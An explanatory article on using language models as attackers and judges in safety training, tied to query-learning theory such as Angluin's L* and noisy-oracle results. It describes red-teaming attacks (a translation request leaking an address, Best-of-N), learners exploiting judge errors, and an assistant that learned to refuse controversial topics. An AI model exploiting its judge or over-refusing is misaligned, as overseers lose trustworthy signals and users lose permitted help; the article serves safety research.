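# Language models as judges and attackers in teaching other models what is forbidden

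## How models replace people as labeller and as tester

Developers of large language models want to prevent some outputs whatever a user types, such as working instructions for a nerve agent or a private person's phone number. They can't list those outputs in advance because each can be worded in endless ways, so they teach the model from examples of what went wrong. This requires reading outputs to label the forbidden ones and searching for inputs that still produce them. People did most of both jobs until about 2022. Language models now do a large share of each, including in commercial development. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI has used trained attacking models in the training of every production model since GPT-5.2.

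### One round of the loop

The *forbidden set* is the collection of outputs, each paired with its input, that the people setting the rules want the model never to produce. The definition includes the input because the same words can be fine in one conversation and a leak in another. The *learner* is the model that developers are training to avoid forbidden outputs, or testing to see whether it does. Papers on attacks tend to call it the target or the victim model, and papers on reinforcement learning call it the policy. The *judge* is a language model or trained classifier that labels an output forbidden or allowed, or scores it. The *attacker model* is a language model that searches for inputs on which the learner produces a forbidden output. The field calls this search red-teaming, whether people or models do it.

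In an invented example, a furniture shop runs an assistant that can read order records, and the shop's rule is that the assistant must never reveal a customer's address. The attacker model starts a round by writing a batch of inputs. In one, it asks outright where a customer named Maria Keller lives. In another, it poses as a courier with a torn label. In a third, it asks for her whole order record in French, for a colleague in Lyon. The learner refuses the first two requests but translates the full record, including her address. The judge then reads each input with its answer and the shop's rule, and labels the translated record forbidden.

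That labelled failure becomes training data. Developers can pair the translation request with a better answer (the record in French, without the address) and train the learner to imitate it. Or they can use reinforcement learning, in which the learner produces many answers, the judge's verdicts supply the rewards, and training makes the high-reward answers more likely. The round then repeats against the updated learner. Requests for French no longer work, so a successful attack has to take another form, perhaps a request for walking directions from the nearest bus stop to the customer's door.

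*ReSI* (2026) proposes a way to run such rounds automatically and gives notation for them. In round $t$, the attack methods draw requests from a pool $S_t$ and turn them into attack inputs $x$ for the current learner $M_t$. The learner replies with $y$, a test $\text{Unsafe}(x, y)$ picks out the violations, and the successful attacks form a dataset $\mathcal{D}_t^{\text{attack}}$ that guides the next round of training. The test's result can differ from whether a pair is actually forbidden. Let $F$ be the forbidden set, and let $J(x, y) = 1$ when the judge flags a pair. Developers want the pairs in $F$ but can collect only those with $J(x, y) = 1$, so the judge's errors also affect the training.

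### Two kinds of query

Learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies what a learner can work out from which information, describes a teacher as a set of *oracles*, sources that answer the learner's queries. In a *membership query*, the learner asks whether a given item belongs to the target set. The judge answers queries of this kind, such as whether this French order record is forbidden as a reply to this request. In an *equivalence query*, the learner asks whether its *hypothesis*, its current idea of the whole target set, is right. The oracle answers with either "yes" or a *counterexample*, an item that the hypothesis classifies wrongly. The attacker model does this job when it finds the translation request.

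An attacker model does the tester's job only roughly. It can produce a counterexample, but it cannot confirm that the learner has the rule right. If a thousand inputs draw no leak, the learner may be sound, or the search may have missed its errors. The classical guarantees assume an oracle that can tell the difference. The attacker model also depends on the judge, because a candidate counts as a counterexample only once the judge has flagged the reply. A bad judge therefore spoils the answers to both labelling and testing queries. The search also usually looks only for leaks. An assistant that refuses to confirm a delivery date has also got the rule wrong, but an attacker model rewarded for leaks will not report that case. Developers have to guard against such refusals separately. Wallace and colleagues, for example, reward the defending model for completing its original task as well as for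 resisting the attack.

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) ran a real test close to the invented case in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. They had a model write 100,000 questions asking for a home address, put them to a chatbot built on DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher, and used a regular expression, a fixed text pattern, as the judge of the replies. Only one reply matched, with the apparently invented address "1234 main street", and they concluded that the chatbot was at low risk of generating valid home addresses. The same procedure found phone numbers in 3,206 of 100,000 replies, so it could detect contact details. But the conclusion about addresses holds for blunt questions and addresses in a standard format, and probably not much further. A text pattern would miss "the blue house opposite the post office", and the prompt used to generate the questions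 asked only for questions about a person's home address, with no mention of couriers or translations. Perez and colleagues note that finding no failures is evidence of low risk on the kind of cases tested.

### What a verdict can be

A judge's verdict has four possible outcomes.

| | The judge flags it | The judge passes it |
|---|---|---|
| **Forbidden output** | Correct flag: the French order record with the street in it | Miss: "the blue house opposite the post office on Alder Row" |
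| **Allowed output** | False alarm: the shop's own address, given to a visitor | Correct pass: a delivery date |

Three ratios summarise how often each outcome occurs:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{correct flags}}{\text{correct flags} + \text{misses}}$$

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{\text{correct passes}}{\text{correct passes} + \text{false alarms}}$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct flags}}{\text{correct flags} + \text{false alarms}}$$

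Sensitivity is the share of forbidden outputs that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of allowed outputs that it passes. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are actually forbidden. It depends on how common forbidden outputs are, so if the loop makes them rarer, precision falls even when sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

As training makes leaks rarer, a larger share of a judge's flags are wrong, unless its specificity is very high. Suppose the shop's assistant gives 1,000 answers to attacks and 100 of them leak. A judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% flags 90 of the leaks and, wrongly, 45 of the 900 harmless answers, so its precision is 90/135, or 67%. In a later round of training, only 10 answers in 1,000 leak. The same judge, with unchanged sensitivity and specificity, flags 9 of these and about 50 of the 990 harmless answers, so its precision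 falls to about 15%. Roughly five in six of the "failures" now entering the training data are harmless answers, and the apparent leak rate is nearly 6% when the true rate is 1%.

Published results are distorted in the same way. They usually report the *attack success rate*, the share of forbidden requests for which the evaluators judge that an attack produced a forbidden output. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of safety judges, corrects reported rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision. In the first round above, that would lower the rate from 13.5% to 9%, below the true rate of 10%, because the correction removes false alarms but can't restore misses. The audit's human labellers read only outputs that an automatic judge had already flagged, since nearly all the rest were refusals or irrelevant text and would have used up the budget. This was a sensible saving, but it measures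 the first judge's precision and leaves its sensitivity unknown.

The term "false positive" can have opposite meanings in different papers. In safety papers, the positive result is usually harm or a successful attack, so a false positive is a false alarm, a harmless answer that the judge flagged. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses the term this way, and so do Perez and colleagues. In papers that reward models for correct answers, for instance in mathematics, the positive result is acceptance, so a false positive is a bad answer that the judge accepted, which corresponds to a miss in safety papers. Sensitivity and specificity are also swapped, so high sensitivity in these papers means that the judge rarely rejects good answers, and does not measure how many bad ones it accepts.

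Perez and colleagues considered misses worse than false alarms. Even if a judge raises many false alarms, people can check the outputs it flags, but the failures it misses never reach them. Developers can reduce misses by lowering the threshold at which the judge flags an output, though this produces more false alarms.

### From crowdworkers to models

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) describes a project in which people did both jobs. In 38,961 attacks, 324 crowdworkers in the United States chatted with an assistant and tried to make it say something harmful. After every turn, the worker saw two possible replies and chose the more harmful one. The same person was therefore both tester and labeller. These choices were used to train a *preference model*, which scores replies for harmlessness, and the assistant was then trained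 to produce replies with high scores. The reward therefore already came from a model, though that model had learned from people's labels.

Models first replaced people in writing the test questions. In the system that Perez and colleagues built in early 2022, one language model wrote questions, the chatbot answered them, and a classifier decided which answers were offensive. Without having seen any examples of successful attacks, the first model wrote half a million questions, of which 18,444 (about 3.7%) drew offensive replies. Perez and colleagues then tried more targeted ways of searching. The failures also differed from those that people had found. Of the 100 noun phrases most strongly tied to offensive replies, 37 did not appear in a comparison dataset from paid human adversaries. Perez and colleagues therefore proposed their method as a complement to manual testing.

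In December 2022, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) then replaced human labels for harmlessness with labels from a model. The assistant being trained produced two replies to a prompt designed to provoke it. A second language model, the feedback model, received the conversation, both replies and one of 16 written principles, such as a request to choose the reply that a wise and ethical person would more likely give. The probabilities it assigned to choosing each reply became the label. The researchers mixed 182,831 of these comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a preference model on them all and used it as the reward for training the assistant. Models also did part of the testers' work, since people had written 42,496 of the provoking prompts and a model had written the other 140,335. People still did the final comparison, in which crowdworkers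 found the new assistants less harmful at a given level of helpfulness.

Since then, models have started to write the standard too. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) starts from a goal in plain language, such as getting a model to produce malware. A large model turns the goal into a rubric, a judge applies it to the target's replies, and the attacker model gets a high reward when the judge finds that an attack succeeded.

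### What developers gained and what they gave up

Nearly every paper gives cost as a reason for replacing people with models. Ganguli and colleagues called manual red-teaming "expensive (and possibly slow)" at scale. They paid most workers between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations, which works out to roughly $60,000 to $75,000 in wages for the whole dataset. That is far less than the cost of training a large model, but the expense becomes a problem when the process has to be repeated, because each updated learner needs new attacks and each change to the rules needs new labels. Bai and colleagues wanted a model as labeller partly so that developers could rewrite a principle and generate the labels again. Wallace and colleagues raise a related problem with fixed collections of attacks, which are so small that a model can overfit to their patterns and stay vulnerable to an attacker that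 adapts.

People were also imperfect testers and labellers. About 50 of the workers in Ganguli and colleagues' study produced about 80% of the attacks, and some workers filled in templates to complete more tasks per hour. Some attacks, such as requests for bomb-making instructions, required expertise that the workers may not have had. Three reviewers later read a sample of the conversations and rated how far each attack had succeeded. Their agreement with each other and with the original worker was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement. The highest agreement was 0.55, among the reviewers alone on a yes-or-no version of the question.

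The other reason given for using models is to protect people from distressing material. Bai and colleagues hoped to spare "an army of human red teamers" some "rather unsavory work". Ganguli and colleagues, however, found low levels of negative emotion when they surveyed their crowdworkers, many of whom enjoyed the task. Worried about harm, they had added warnings and let people choose topics within their own tolerance. These were volunteers with safeguards and a choice of topic, so the results may not apply to people who read the worst material all day.

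Another reason to use models concerns future systems. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) argues that supervision gets harder as a system's abilities outgrow the supervisor's, and that people can't be the only overseers of sufficiently powerful systems.

Developers who replaced people with models gave up a labeller whose mistakes had little to do with the learner's. When a tired reader misses a leak, the reason is unrelated to how the learner was trained. A judge trained on similar text by a similar method may well share the learner's blind spots. People also disagree with each other, which at least marks the hard cases, while a model may return the same wrong label every time (a *persistent error*). In 2022 this concern rested more on argument than on measurement. Shah and colleagues apply the same reasoning to teams of people when they recommend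 separating the red team from the developers of the safeguards, to lower the risk of "shared blind spots".

Training can carry a labeller's quirks into the learner whether the labeller is a person or a program. Bai and colleagues recount that crowdworkers in Anthropic's earlier project favoured evasive replies to harmful questions, and that the assistant trained on their choices often gave canned answers and refused controversial topics altogether. They also concede that when developers need less human feedback, it becomes easier to release a system that people have hardly looked at.

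### How the arrangement can fail

The judge can make mistakes. In the shop example, it passes "the blue house opposite the post office" as acceptable, so that leak stays out of the training data. If such errors were random, the judge would catch most other leaks of the same kind, and the learner would still pick up the rule.

The problem is worse when the judge makes the same errors as the learner. If neither model treats map coordinates as an address, the learner gives them out, the judge passes them, the attacker model gets no reward, and the record of the round shows no violation. Setups that invite this are fairly common. Perez and colleagues used Gopher as both the attacker model and the basis of the chatbot, and a smaller Gopher as the starting point for the classifier. They saw an advantage in having the attacker resemble its target, since it would then tend to ask about things the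 target had memorised. However, a judge that resembles the target is more likely to miss the target's errors. Padmakumar and colleagues tried using the target as its own judge during training, and when the target was the small open model Qwen3-8B, the attacker, the target and the judge all came from one model. They used other evaluators for their final tests.

Finally, the learner or the attacker model can exploit the judge's errors. *Judge exploitation* means raising a score through the judge's mistakes rather than through the behaviour the judge was meant to measure. It doesn't require intent. If the judge passes an answer that opens with a refusal and then gives the forbidden instructions, reinforcement learning makes such answers more frequent. Bai and colleagues saw a mild version when they trained for too long against their preference model, and the assistant began adding stock phrases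 such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its replies.

Repeated attempts alone can make an attack appear successful, because each reply gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. The attack known as Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts at one request and keeps the reply that a judge rates most harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that this attack benefits disproportionately from false alarms. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 10,000 harmless replies is $1 - 0.999^{10000}$, or more than 99.99%. The attack is then recorded as a success even though the learner produced nothing harmful.

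## What theory guarantees when the teacher never errs

Suppose the judge labels every item correctly and the tester finds a counterexample whenever one exists. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) works out what a learner can achieve with such a teacher. The learner has to *exactly identify* the target set, which means stopping after finitely many queries and outputting a description that agrees with the target on every item. The teacher doesn't have to choose helpful counterexamples, so a learning method counts as successful only if it works whichever ones the teacher returns.

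The best-known result concerns *finite automata*, machines with a fixed number of states that read a string one letter at a time and accept or reject it depending on the state they end in. In 1987 Angluin published an algorithm, L*, that identifies any finite automaton from membership and equivalence queries. Its running time is polynomial in $n$, the number of states in the smallest automaton for the target, and $m$, the length of the longest counterexample. She called a teacher who answers both kinds of query a "minimally adequate teacher".

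### Learning "no two b's in a row"

In a small example of the algorithm, strings consist of the letters a and b, and a string is allowed unless it contains two b's in a row. The learner is given the alphabet but not the rule. It keeps a table whose rows are beginnings of strings and whose columns are endings, and it fills each cell with the teacher's label for the string formed by joining the two. The learner treats beginnings with identical rows as the same state.

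The learner starts with the empty string as its only ending and asks whether the empty string, a and b are allowed. All three are, so their rows are identical, and the first hypothesis is a one-state automaton that allows every string. The learner submits this hypothesis as an equivalence query, and the teacher returns the counterexample bb.

The learner now adds b and bb to its list of beginnings. The empty string and b are both allowed, so they still look like one state. But adding b to the empty string gives b, which is allowed, while adding b to b gives bb, which is forbidden. Because the same letter leads to different labels, the two beginnings can't share a state. The learner therefore adds the ending b as a second column and asks for the missing labels.

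| Beginning | As it stands | With b added |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | allowed | allowed |
| b | allowed | forbidden |
| bb | forbidden | forbidden |
| a | allowed | allowed |
| ba | allowed | allowed |
| bba | forbidden | forbidden |
| bbb | forbidden | forbidden |

The first three rows all differ, which gives three states, and the other four show how letters move the automaton between them. The row for ba matches the row for the empty string, so an a after a single b returns the automaton to its start state. The rows for bba and bbb match the row for bb, so a string that breaks the rule still breaks it whatever letters follow. This automaton is correct, and the teacher answers "yes" to the second equivalence query. The learner has used two equivalence queries and the labels of eleven strings.

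*CS 4510*, a set of university lecture notes on automata, gives two conditions the table must meet before the learner may submit a hypothesis. The table is *closed* if adding a letter to any state's beginning always gives a row that already stands for a state. It is *consistent* if beginnings with equal rows still have equal rows after the same letter is added to each. Without its second column, the table was inconsistent.

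The process must end because two beginnings that lead to the same state of the true automaton always have the same row. The table therefore never has more than $n$ distinct rows, and every counterexample adds at least one. This means the learner submits at most $n - 1$ wrong hypotheses. In this example the limit is two, and the learner submitted only one.

### Why the learner needs both kinds of query

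Labels alone can't identify an automaton, because infinitely many automata agree with any finite set of labels. Knowing the size of the target doesn't help much. Suppose the target set contains a single secret string of $n$ binary digits. An automaton with $n + 2$ states can recognise it, but a learner that guesses strings may get the answer "no" until only one candidate is left, which takes $2^n - 1$ queries. For 40 digits, that is about a trillion. Angluin's bound also covers equivalence queries to which the teacher answers only "yes" or "no", without a counterexample. A tester who reports that a model failed is therefore much more useful if they also provide the failing input.

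With equivalence queries alone, the learner can eventually identify a finite automaton by proposing all possible automata in order until the teacher says "yes", but this takes far too long. Angluin (1990), in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries*, proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can identify finite automata using only these queries. Her proof doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture about computational complexity.

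In another of Angluin's results from 1988, the learner uses counterexamples to find where its hypothesis fails and labels to find which features are responsible. The result concerns rules that list forbidden combinations of features, which logicians call monotone DNF formulas. In the furniture shop, the list might forbid any reply that contains a customer's name together with a street, or an order number together with map coordinates. The learner begins with an empty list, and the tester returns a forbidden reply that contains a name, a street, a greeting and a delivery date. The learner then removes one feature at a time and asks the judge whether the rest is still forbidden. The reply stays forbidden without the greeting and the date, but not without the name or the street, so the learner adds the name and street to its list as a forbidden pair.

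For a rule with $m$ combinations over $n$ features, this takes at most $m + 1$ equivalence queries and $mn$ membership queries. With 21 combinations and 40 features, the limits are 22 and 840. Angluin also constructed a class of rules of this size for which any learner may need more than a million queries if its equivalence queries don't return counterexamples.

### Random samples in place of an equivalence query

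Nobody can answer an equivalence query about a large language model. Angluin doubted that even a human expert could be expected to answer one correctly about an ordinary concept, and suggested random testing as a practical substitute. The tester draws items from a probability distribution $D$, each with its correct label, and compares the labels with the hypothesis. Any disagreement is a counterexample. If there is none, the learner proceeds as though the teacher had said "yes".

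The learner then gets a weaker guarantee, now known as *probably approximately correct* learning, which goes back to a criterion that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. It has two parameters. The accuracy $\varepsilon$ is the error rate that the developers are willing to tolerate on items drawn from $D$, and $\delta$ is the risk they accept of ending up with a worse hypothesis than that. To replace the $i$-th equivalence query, the tester needs

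$$q_i = \left\lceil \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + i \ln 2\right)\right\rceil$$

samples. The derivation is short. If a hypothesis is wrong on at least a share $\varepsilon$ of the items, one sample fails to expose it with probability at most $1 - \varepsilon$, and all $q_i$ samples fail with probability at most $(1 - \varepsilon)^{q_i}$, which is no more than $\delta / 2^i$. Adding this up over all the checks gives at most $\delta/2 + \delta/4 + \delta/8 + \dots = \delta$. Later checks need more samples because every check is another opportunity for a bad hypothesis to pass by luck.

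With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the first check takes 3,689 samples, the tenth takes 9,928, and all ten take about 68,000 in total. That is a lot for people to read but very little for a language model. However, the calculation assumes that all 68,000 labels are right, and the guarantee applies only to the distribution that the tester sampled.

The second limit matters a great deal when someone is trying to make the model fail. Suppose the shop samples its ordinary traffic, in which one request in a million asks for an order record in French, and the assistant leaks an address every time. Its error rate under $D$ is 0.000001, a thousandth of the tolerated rate, so the assistant meets the standard. But someone who has discovered the trick and sends only such requests sees an error rate of 100%. Lowering $\varepsilon$ to one in a million raises the first check to about 3.7 million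 samples and still covers only the attacks that already occur in the traffic. The sample of 100,000 questions about home addresses in Perez and colleagues' test had the same limit.

In the secret-string problem, an answer can be approximately correct without identifying the string. Exact identification may take $2^n - 1$ queries, while Angluin's sampling method needs a number that grows only in proportion to $n$. If none of the samples is the secret string, the method outputs any string that hasn't come up yet. This guess is almost certainly wrong, but it counts as a success because the guess and the true secret are both so rare under $D$ that confusing them hardly affects the error rate. That standard would be sensible for a spam filter, but not when the secret string is a phrase that unlocks instructions for a nerve agent.

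### Counterexample-guided synthesis

In some fields a real equivalence check is available. Engineers who generate programs from formal specifications use a loop called *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis*. A learner proposes a program that fits the examples so far, a verifier searches for an input on which the program violates the specification, and the learner adds that input to its examples and tries again. Say the program should return the larger of two numbers, and the only example is that 5 and 2 give 5. The learner might propose "return the first number". The verifier then finds a counterexample, such as the inputs 1 and 4, for which the program returns 1 instead of 4. The verifier is typically a logic solver that can check all inputs together instead of trying them one by one.

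*A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) develops a general framework for such loops. Jha and Seshia point out that engineers doing synthesis choose or build the oracle, so its design is part of the solution, whereas in Angluin's setting the learner has to take the oracle as given. Developers who pick a judge and train an attacker model are in the same position as these engineers. Jha and Seshia assume that the oracle is *sound*, meaning that it responds correctly to every query. They leave this notion informal, and their theorems don't cover an oracle that sometimes gives a wrong answer.

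Their framework also distinguishes two kinds of query. A *correctness query* always returns a counterexample if the hypothesis is wrong, so a "yes" proves that the hypothesis is correct. A *counterexample query* can miss counterexamples that exist, so an empty result doesn't prove this. An attacker model can answer at most the weaker counterexample query, and only if the judge raises no false alarms.

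Jha and Seshia then asked whether it matters which counterexamples the verifier returns. They ranked all items by size and assumed that the learner also sees an endless stream of allowed examples. They measured power by which families of rules the learner can eventually learn. Always returning the smallest counterexample adds no power over returning an arbitrary one, because the learner can find the smallest itself by testing smaller items one at a time until the verifier rejects one. This may take many extra queries, so small counterexamples could still save time, but Jha and Seshia didn't analyse speed for infinite families.

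Restricting the verifier to small counterexamples does have a cost. One common form of testing takes a run that is known to be correct and varies it, which tends to produce errors no larger than the correct run. Jha and Seshia modelled this with a verifier that returns only counterexamples smaller than some allowed example the learner has already seen. For a learner with unlimited memory, they found this verifier strictly weaker than an unrestricted one. To see why, suppose the possible rules are "up to 1 letter", "up to 2 letters" and so on, plus "any length". The learner can propose "any length", and an unrestricted verifier will return a string that is too long if there is a limit. The restricted verifier has nothing to return, because every forbidden string is longer than every allowed one, so the learner can't distinguish "any length" from a limit it hasn't reached yet. (Jha and Seshia's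 own example leaves out "any length". Without it, though, a learner can succeed from allowed examples alone by always guessing the greatest length so far, so the argument seems to need the extra rule.)

The result changes for a learner that keeps only its current hypothesis and a fixed amount of other information. Neither verifier is then stronger, since each makes some families learnable that the other doesn't. The restricted verifier has an unexpected advantage because its replies depend on the largest allowed example so far, which lets the learner recover forgotten examples by choosing its hypotheses carefully. A language model in training is probably closer to this second learner, because it carries its weights from round to round, not a list of everything it has seen.

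When the family of possible rules is finite, the learner is sure to finish, and the question becomes how many counterexamples it needs. Jha and Seshia proved a lower bound using the *teaching dimension*, a measure due to Sally Goldman and Michael Kearns. This is the number of labelled examples that an ideally helpful teacher needs to single out the target, for whichever rule in the family is hardest to teach:

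$$TD(\mathcal{C}) = \max_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \; \min_{\tau \in T(c)} |\tau|$$

Here $\mathcal{C}$ is the family of rules, $T(c)$ contains all the sequences of labelled examples that fit rule $c$ and no other, and $|\tau|$ is the length of a sequence. No loop of this kind is guaranteed to finish with fewer counterexamples than the teaching dimension. The teaching dimension is at most $|\mathcal{C}| - 1$, and some families reach this bound.

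In the secret-string example, suppose the family contains one rule for each 40-digit binary string, forbidding only that string, and one more rule that forbids nothing. A helpful teacher can convey any of the first rules with a single example, the secret string itself. To convey that nothing is forbidden, the teacher has to show all $2^{40}$ strings with the label "allowed", since any string left out could be the secret. So even with a perfect teacher, it can take one example to show that a model has a hidden trigger and about a trillion to show that it has none, unless the developers can rule out most of the possibilities in some other way.

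### A language model with a perfect teacher

These theorems describe purpose-built learners that never contradict an example they have already received. Language models can contradict earlier examples, so how much a perfect teacher helps them has to be tested. *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (Liu, Sala and colleagues, 2026) tests this with *regular expressions*, compact text patterns that describe the same sets of strings as finite automata. Two regular expressions can be compared exactly. The verifier converts the model's proposal and the target into automata, constructs a third automaton that accepts the strings on which they disagree, and draws counterexamples from it. If there are no such strings, the proposal is correct.

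The learner was usually gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Its weights stayed fixed, so it learned only from the examples in its prompt. Liu and colleagues compared three conditions. In the baseline, the model received random labelled strings, starting with 3 and going up to 3,000. In the second, it started with at most 8 labelled strings and received up to 250 counterexamples a round for at most 12 rounds. The third added a workflow that required the model to explain what was wrong with its last attempt and gave it up to three tries to repair a proposal that was malformed or contradicted the examples.

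They grouped the targets by how deeply the repetition operator was nested. On the simple patterns with the deepest nesting (four levels), the model found the target in 3.2% of runs with random examples, 23.8% with counterexamples and 38.1% with the full workflow. On a richer pattern language, closer to what programmers use, the figures for the hardest group were 38.9%, 68.5% and 74.1%. Counterexamples account for about 21 of the 35 percentage points gained on the simple patterns and 30 of the 35 on the richer ones. On patterns with no nesting, all three methods succeeded every time.

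Part of this gain comes from how the counterexamples were written. Liu and colleagues merged similar strings into *clusters*, so that S[0-9]#run stands for ten strings that differ in one digit. Their smaller experiments give a rough breakdown for simple patterns with three levels of nesting, based on a single run on each of 21 targets. The model solved 4 targets from random strings, 8 from ordinary counterexamples, 13 from clustered ones and 16 with the full workflow. (The run with ordinary counterexamples also lacked an instruction to prefer short patterns, which made little difference elsewhere.) In Jha and Seshia's theory, using minimal rather than arbitrary counterexamples doesn't change what a learner can eventually learn, but the way counterexamples are presented matters a lot when a language model has only twelve rounds.

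The other ablations are less conclusive. On the same group of simple patterns, removing the repair attempts lowered success from 76.2% to 66.7%, while removing the explanation step changed nothing. On the hardest patterns in the richer language, removing the explanation step raised success from 77.8% to 88.9%. These percentages fit 18 runs, so the difference is two runs and may well be chance. Liu and colleagues conclude that counterexamples account for most of the improvement, and their data support this much better than they support any ranking of the workflow's parts.

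Even with a teacher that never erred, gpt-oss-120b failed in more than 60% of runs on the hardest simple patterns. None of the targets needed more than nine states, so L* would have identified them all if the verifier also answered membership queries. The weakness therefore lies in the learner. Liu and colleagues added the repair attempts because models sometimes proposed patterns that contradicted examples in their own prompt. With the same teacher and targets, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting solved 85.7%, compared with 38.1% for gpt-oss-120b.

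### What a model teacher takes away

When language models serve as judge and attacker, two assumptions behind these results no longer hold. The first is that the labels are correct. In the example with a's and b's, suppose the judge wrongly flags the string bab. The row for ba is then "allowed, forbidden", the same as the row for b, so the learner concludes that an a after a b changes nothing. Its next hypothesis is "at most one b in the whole string", which is too strict. A complete equivalence query would expose the mistake with a string such as baab. A tester who looks only for leaks would never find it, because every string the hypothesis allows is also allowed under the true rule. If the judge's error is persistent, asking about bab again won't help either.

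The second assumption is that the search is complete. The learner's first hypothesis in that example allowed everything, and it changed only because the tester found the counterexample bb. If the tester had missed bb, the learner would have treated the lack of a counterexample as a "yes" and stopped with a rule that forbids nothing. Almost any search finds bb quickly among short strings made from two letters, but every search that developers can practically run could miss a secret string of 40 digits.

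## What theory says when the teacher errs

How much damage a wrong label does depends first on whether the judge would give the same wrong label again.

### Errors that repetition removes

Suppose a judge mislabels any item with a probability of 10%, and each answer is a fresh draw. Developers can then ask several times and take the majority answer. With five answers the majority is wrong 0.9% of the time, and with eleven, 0.03%. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997), in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, credit the computer scientist Yasubumi Sakakibara with turning this into a general method in 1991. It is fairly cheap. If the learner asks $r$ questions, the judge's error rate is $\eta$, and the developers accept a risk $\delta$ that any majority is wrong, a standard bound says that

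$$k \ge \frac{\ln(r/\delta)}{2\left(\frac{1}{2}-\eta\right)^2}$$

answers per question are enough. The learner of forbidden combinations in the furniture shop needed at most 840 labels. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, it would need 31 answers for each, or 26,040 in all.

Many of a language model's mistakes are probably not like this. Suppose a judge samples its answers and flags the leak "the blue house opposite the post office" one time in ten. A majority vote over eleven answers would catch it only 0.03% of the time, because voting makes the judge's usual answer even more likely, whether or not it is right. Developers could instead flag the reply if any of the eleven answers flags it, which would catch this leak 69% of the time. But this would also flag 69% of the harmless replies that the judge flags one time in ten.

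The theory therefore treats persistent errors separately. Angluin and Kriķis's group point out that they are the harder case, because a learner can turn fresh errors into persistent ones by storing the first answer to each question. An algorithm that copes with persistent errors thus copes with both. Fresh errors also give the learner some information, since two different answers to the same question show that one of them is wrong.

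Another remedy is to ask about related items. Dana Ron and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed in 1995 that a learner can approximate a finite automaton this way despite a high rate of persistent errors, if the errors are random. The shop's developers might ask about "the blue house across from the post office" and a dozen other paraphrases. This works only if the judge's errors on the paraphrases are unrelated. A judge that doesn't treat landmarks as addresses will pass them all.

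### When the judge can't answer

In *Randomly Fallible Teachers*, Angluin and Slonim (1994) studied a judge with gaps in its knowledge. For each item, the judge has probability $p$ of answering "I don't know", and it gives the same answer every time it is asked about that item. All its other labels are correct, and the tester never errs. The target is a list of forbidden combinations of features, like the shop's rule.

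The earlier method of removing features from a forbidden reply one at a time can stall when the judge can't label some replies. In the example with a name, a street, a greeting and a delivery date, suppose the judge can't label the version without the greeting or the version without the date. Removing the name or the street makes the reply allowed, so the learner has no smaller reply that it knows to be forbidden. Angluin and Slonim's learner therefore drops several features together, here the greeting and the date, since the judge may have a label for the result. It also adds the combinations that the judge couldn't label to its list as guesses. If a guess would rule out an allowed reply, the tester eventually returns a counterexample and the learner deletes the guess.

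As long as the judge can answer about half the questions, dropping one feature at a time is enough to keep the number of queries low. Each counterexample has at least an even chance of yielding a new combination, so the expected number of queries grows like $mn^2$ for $m$ combinations over $n$ features. If the judge can answer only 10% of questions, the formula calls for dropping up to four features together. For a reply with 40 features, that raises the number of variants to check at each step from 40 to as many as 102,090.

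With a small change, the method also works when the judge misses some forbidden items but never raises a false alarm. The learner treats every "allowed" as "I don't know" and relies on the tester to remove the bad guesses. False alarms are harder to handle. If the judge wrongly flags a reply containing only a customer's name, the learner strips the original reply down to that name and continues from there. Angluin and Slonim found no simple fix for this. Perez and colleagues worried more about misses, but in Angluin and Slonim's setting the perfect tester makes up for them.

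Angluin and Slonim note that the algorithm fails if the equivalence oracle, which tests the learner's hypotheses, ever accepts a wrong one.

The gaps also have to be scattered. Suppose the judge can't label any reply that contains both a customer's name and a phrase in French, which covers a quarter of all possible combinations of features. If every forbidden combination includes those two features, the judge can't confirm that any reply is forbidden. The learner then has only equivalence queries, and learning the list of forbidden combinations from those alone takes exponential time. If the same number of gaps were spread at random, they would barely slow the learner down. A language model's gaps are likely to follow topics, languages or formats, so the clustered case seems more realistic. Angluin and Slonim considered random gaps unnatural and chose them because they are easier to analyse.

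### When the judge gives wrong answers

Three years later, Angluin and colleagues dropped the assumption that the judge's failures are random. In their model, an opponent picks the items on which the judge fails so as to do the most harm. A *limited* oracle answers "I don't know" on those items, and a *malicious* oracle may give the wrong label. The failures are persistent, but the tester is still perfect. A budget $L$ caps the number of affected strings plus their total length, and the learner may take time polynomial in $L$ as well as in the usual quantities.

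Angluin and colleagues proved that a learner can exactly identify lists of forbidden combinations, decision trees and finite automata even with a malicious oracle. The earlier rule "no two b's in a row" shows why this is possible. When the judge wrongly flags bab, its labels are all correct for a slightly different rule, "no two b's in a row, and not bab". An automaton with a few more states can represent that rule. Once the learner submits it, the only counterexample left is bab. Counterexamples carry correct labels, so the learner knows that the judge was wrong about bab and can correct its rule to allow it. Angluin and colleagues also proved a general version for any family of rules that is learnable from a perfect teacher and whose rules can include a list of exceptions without growing much.

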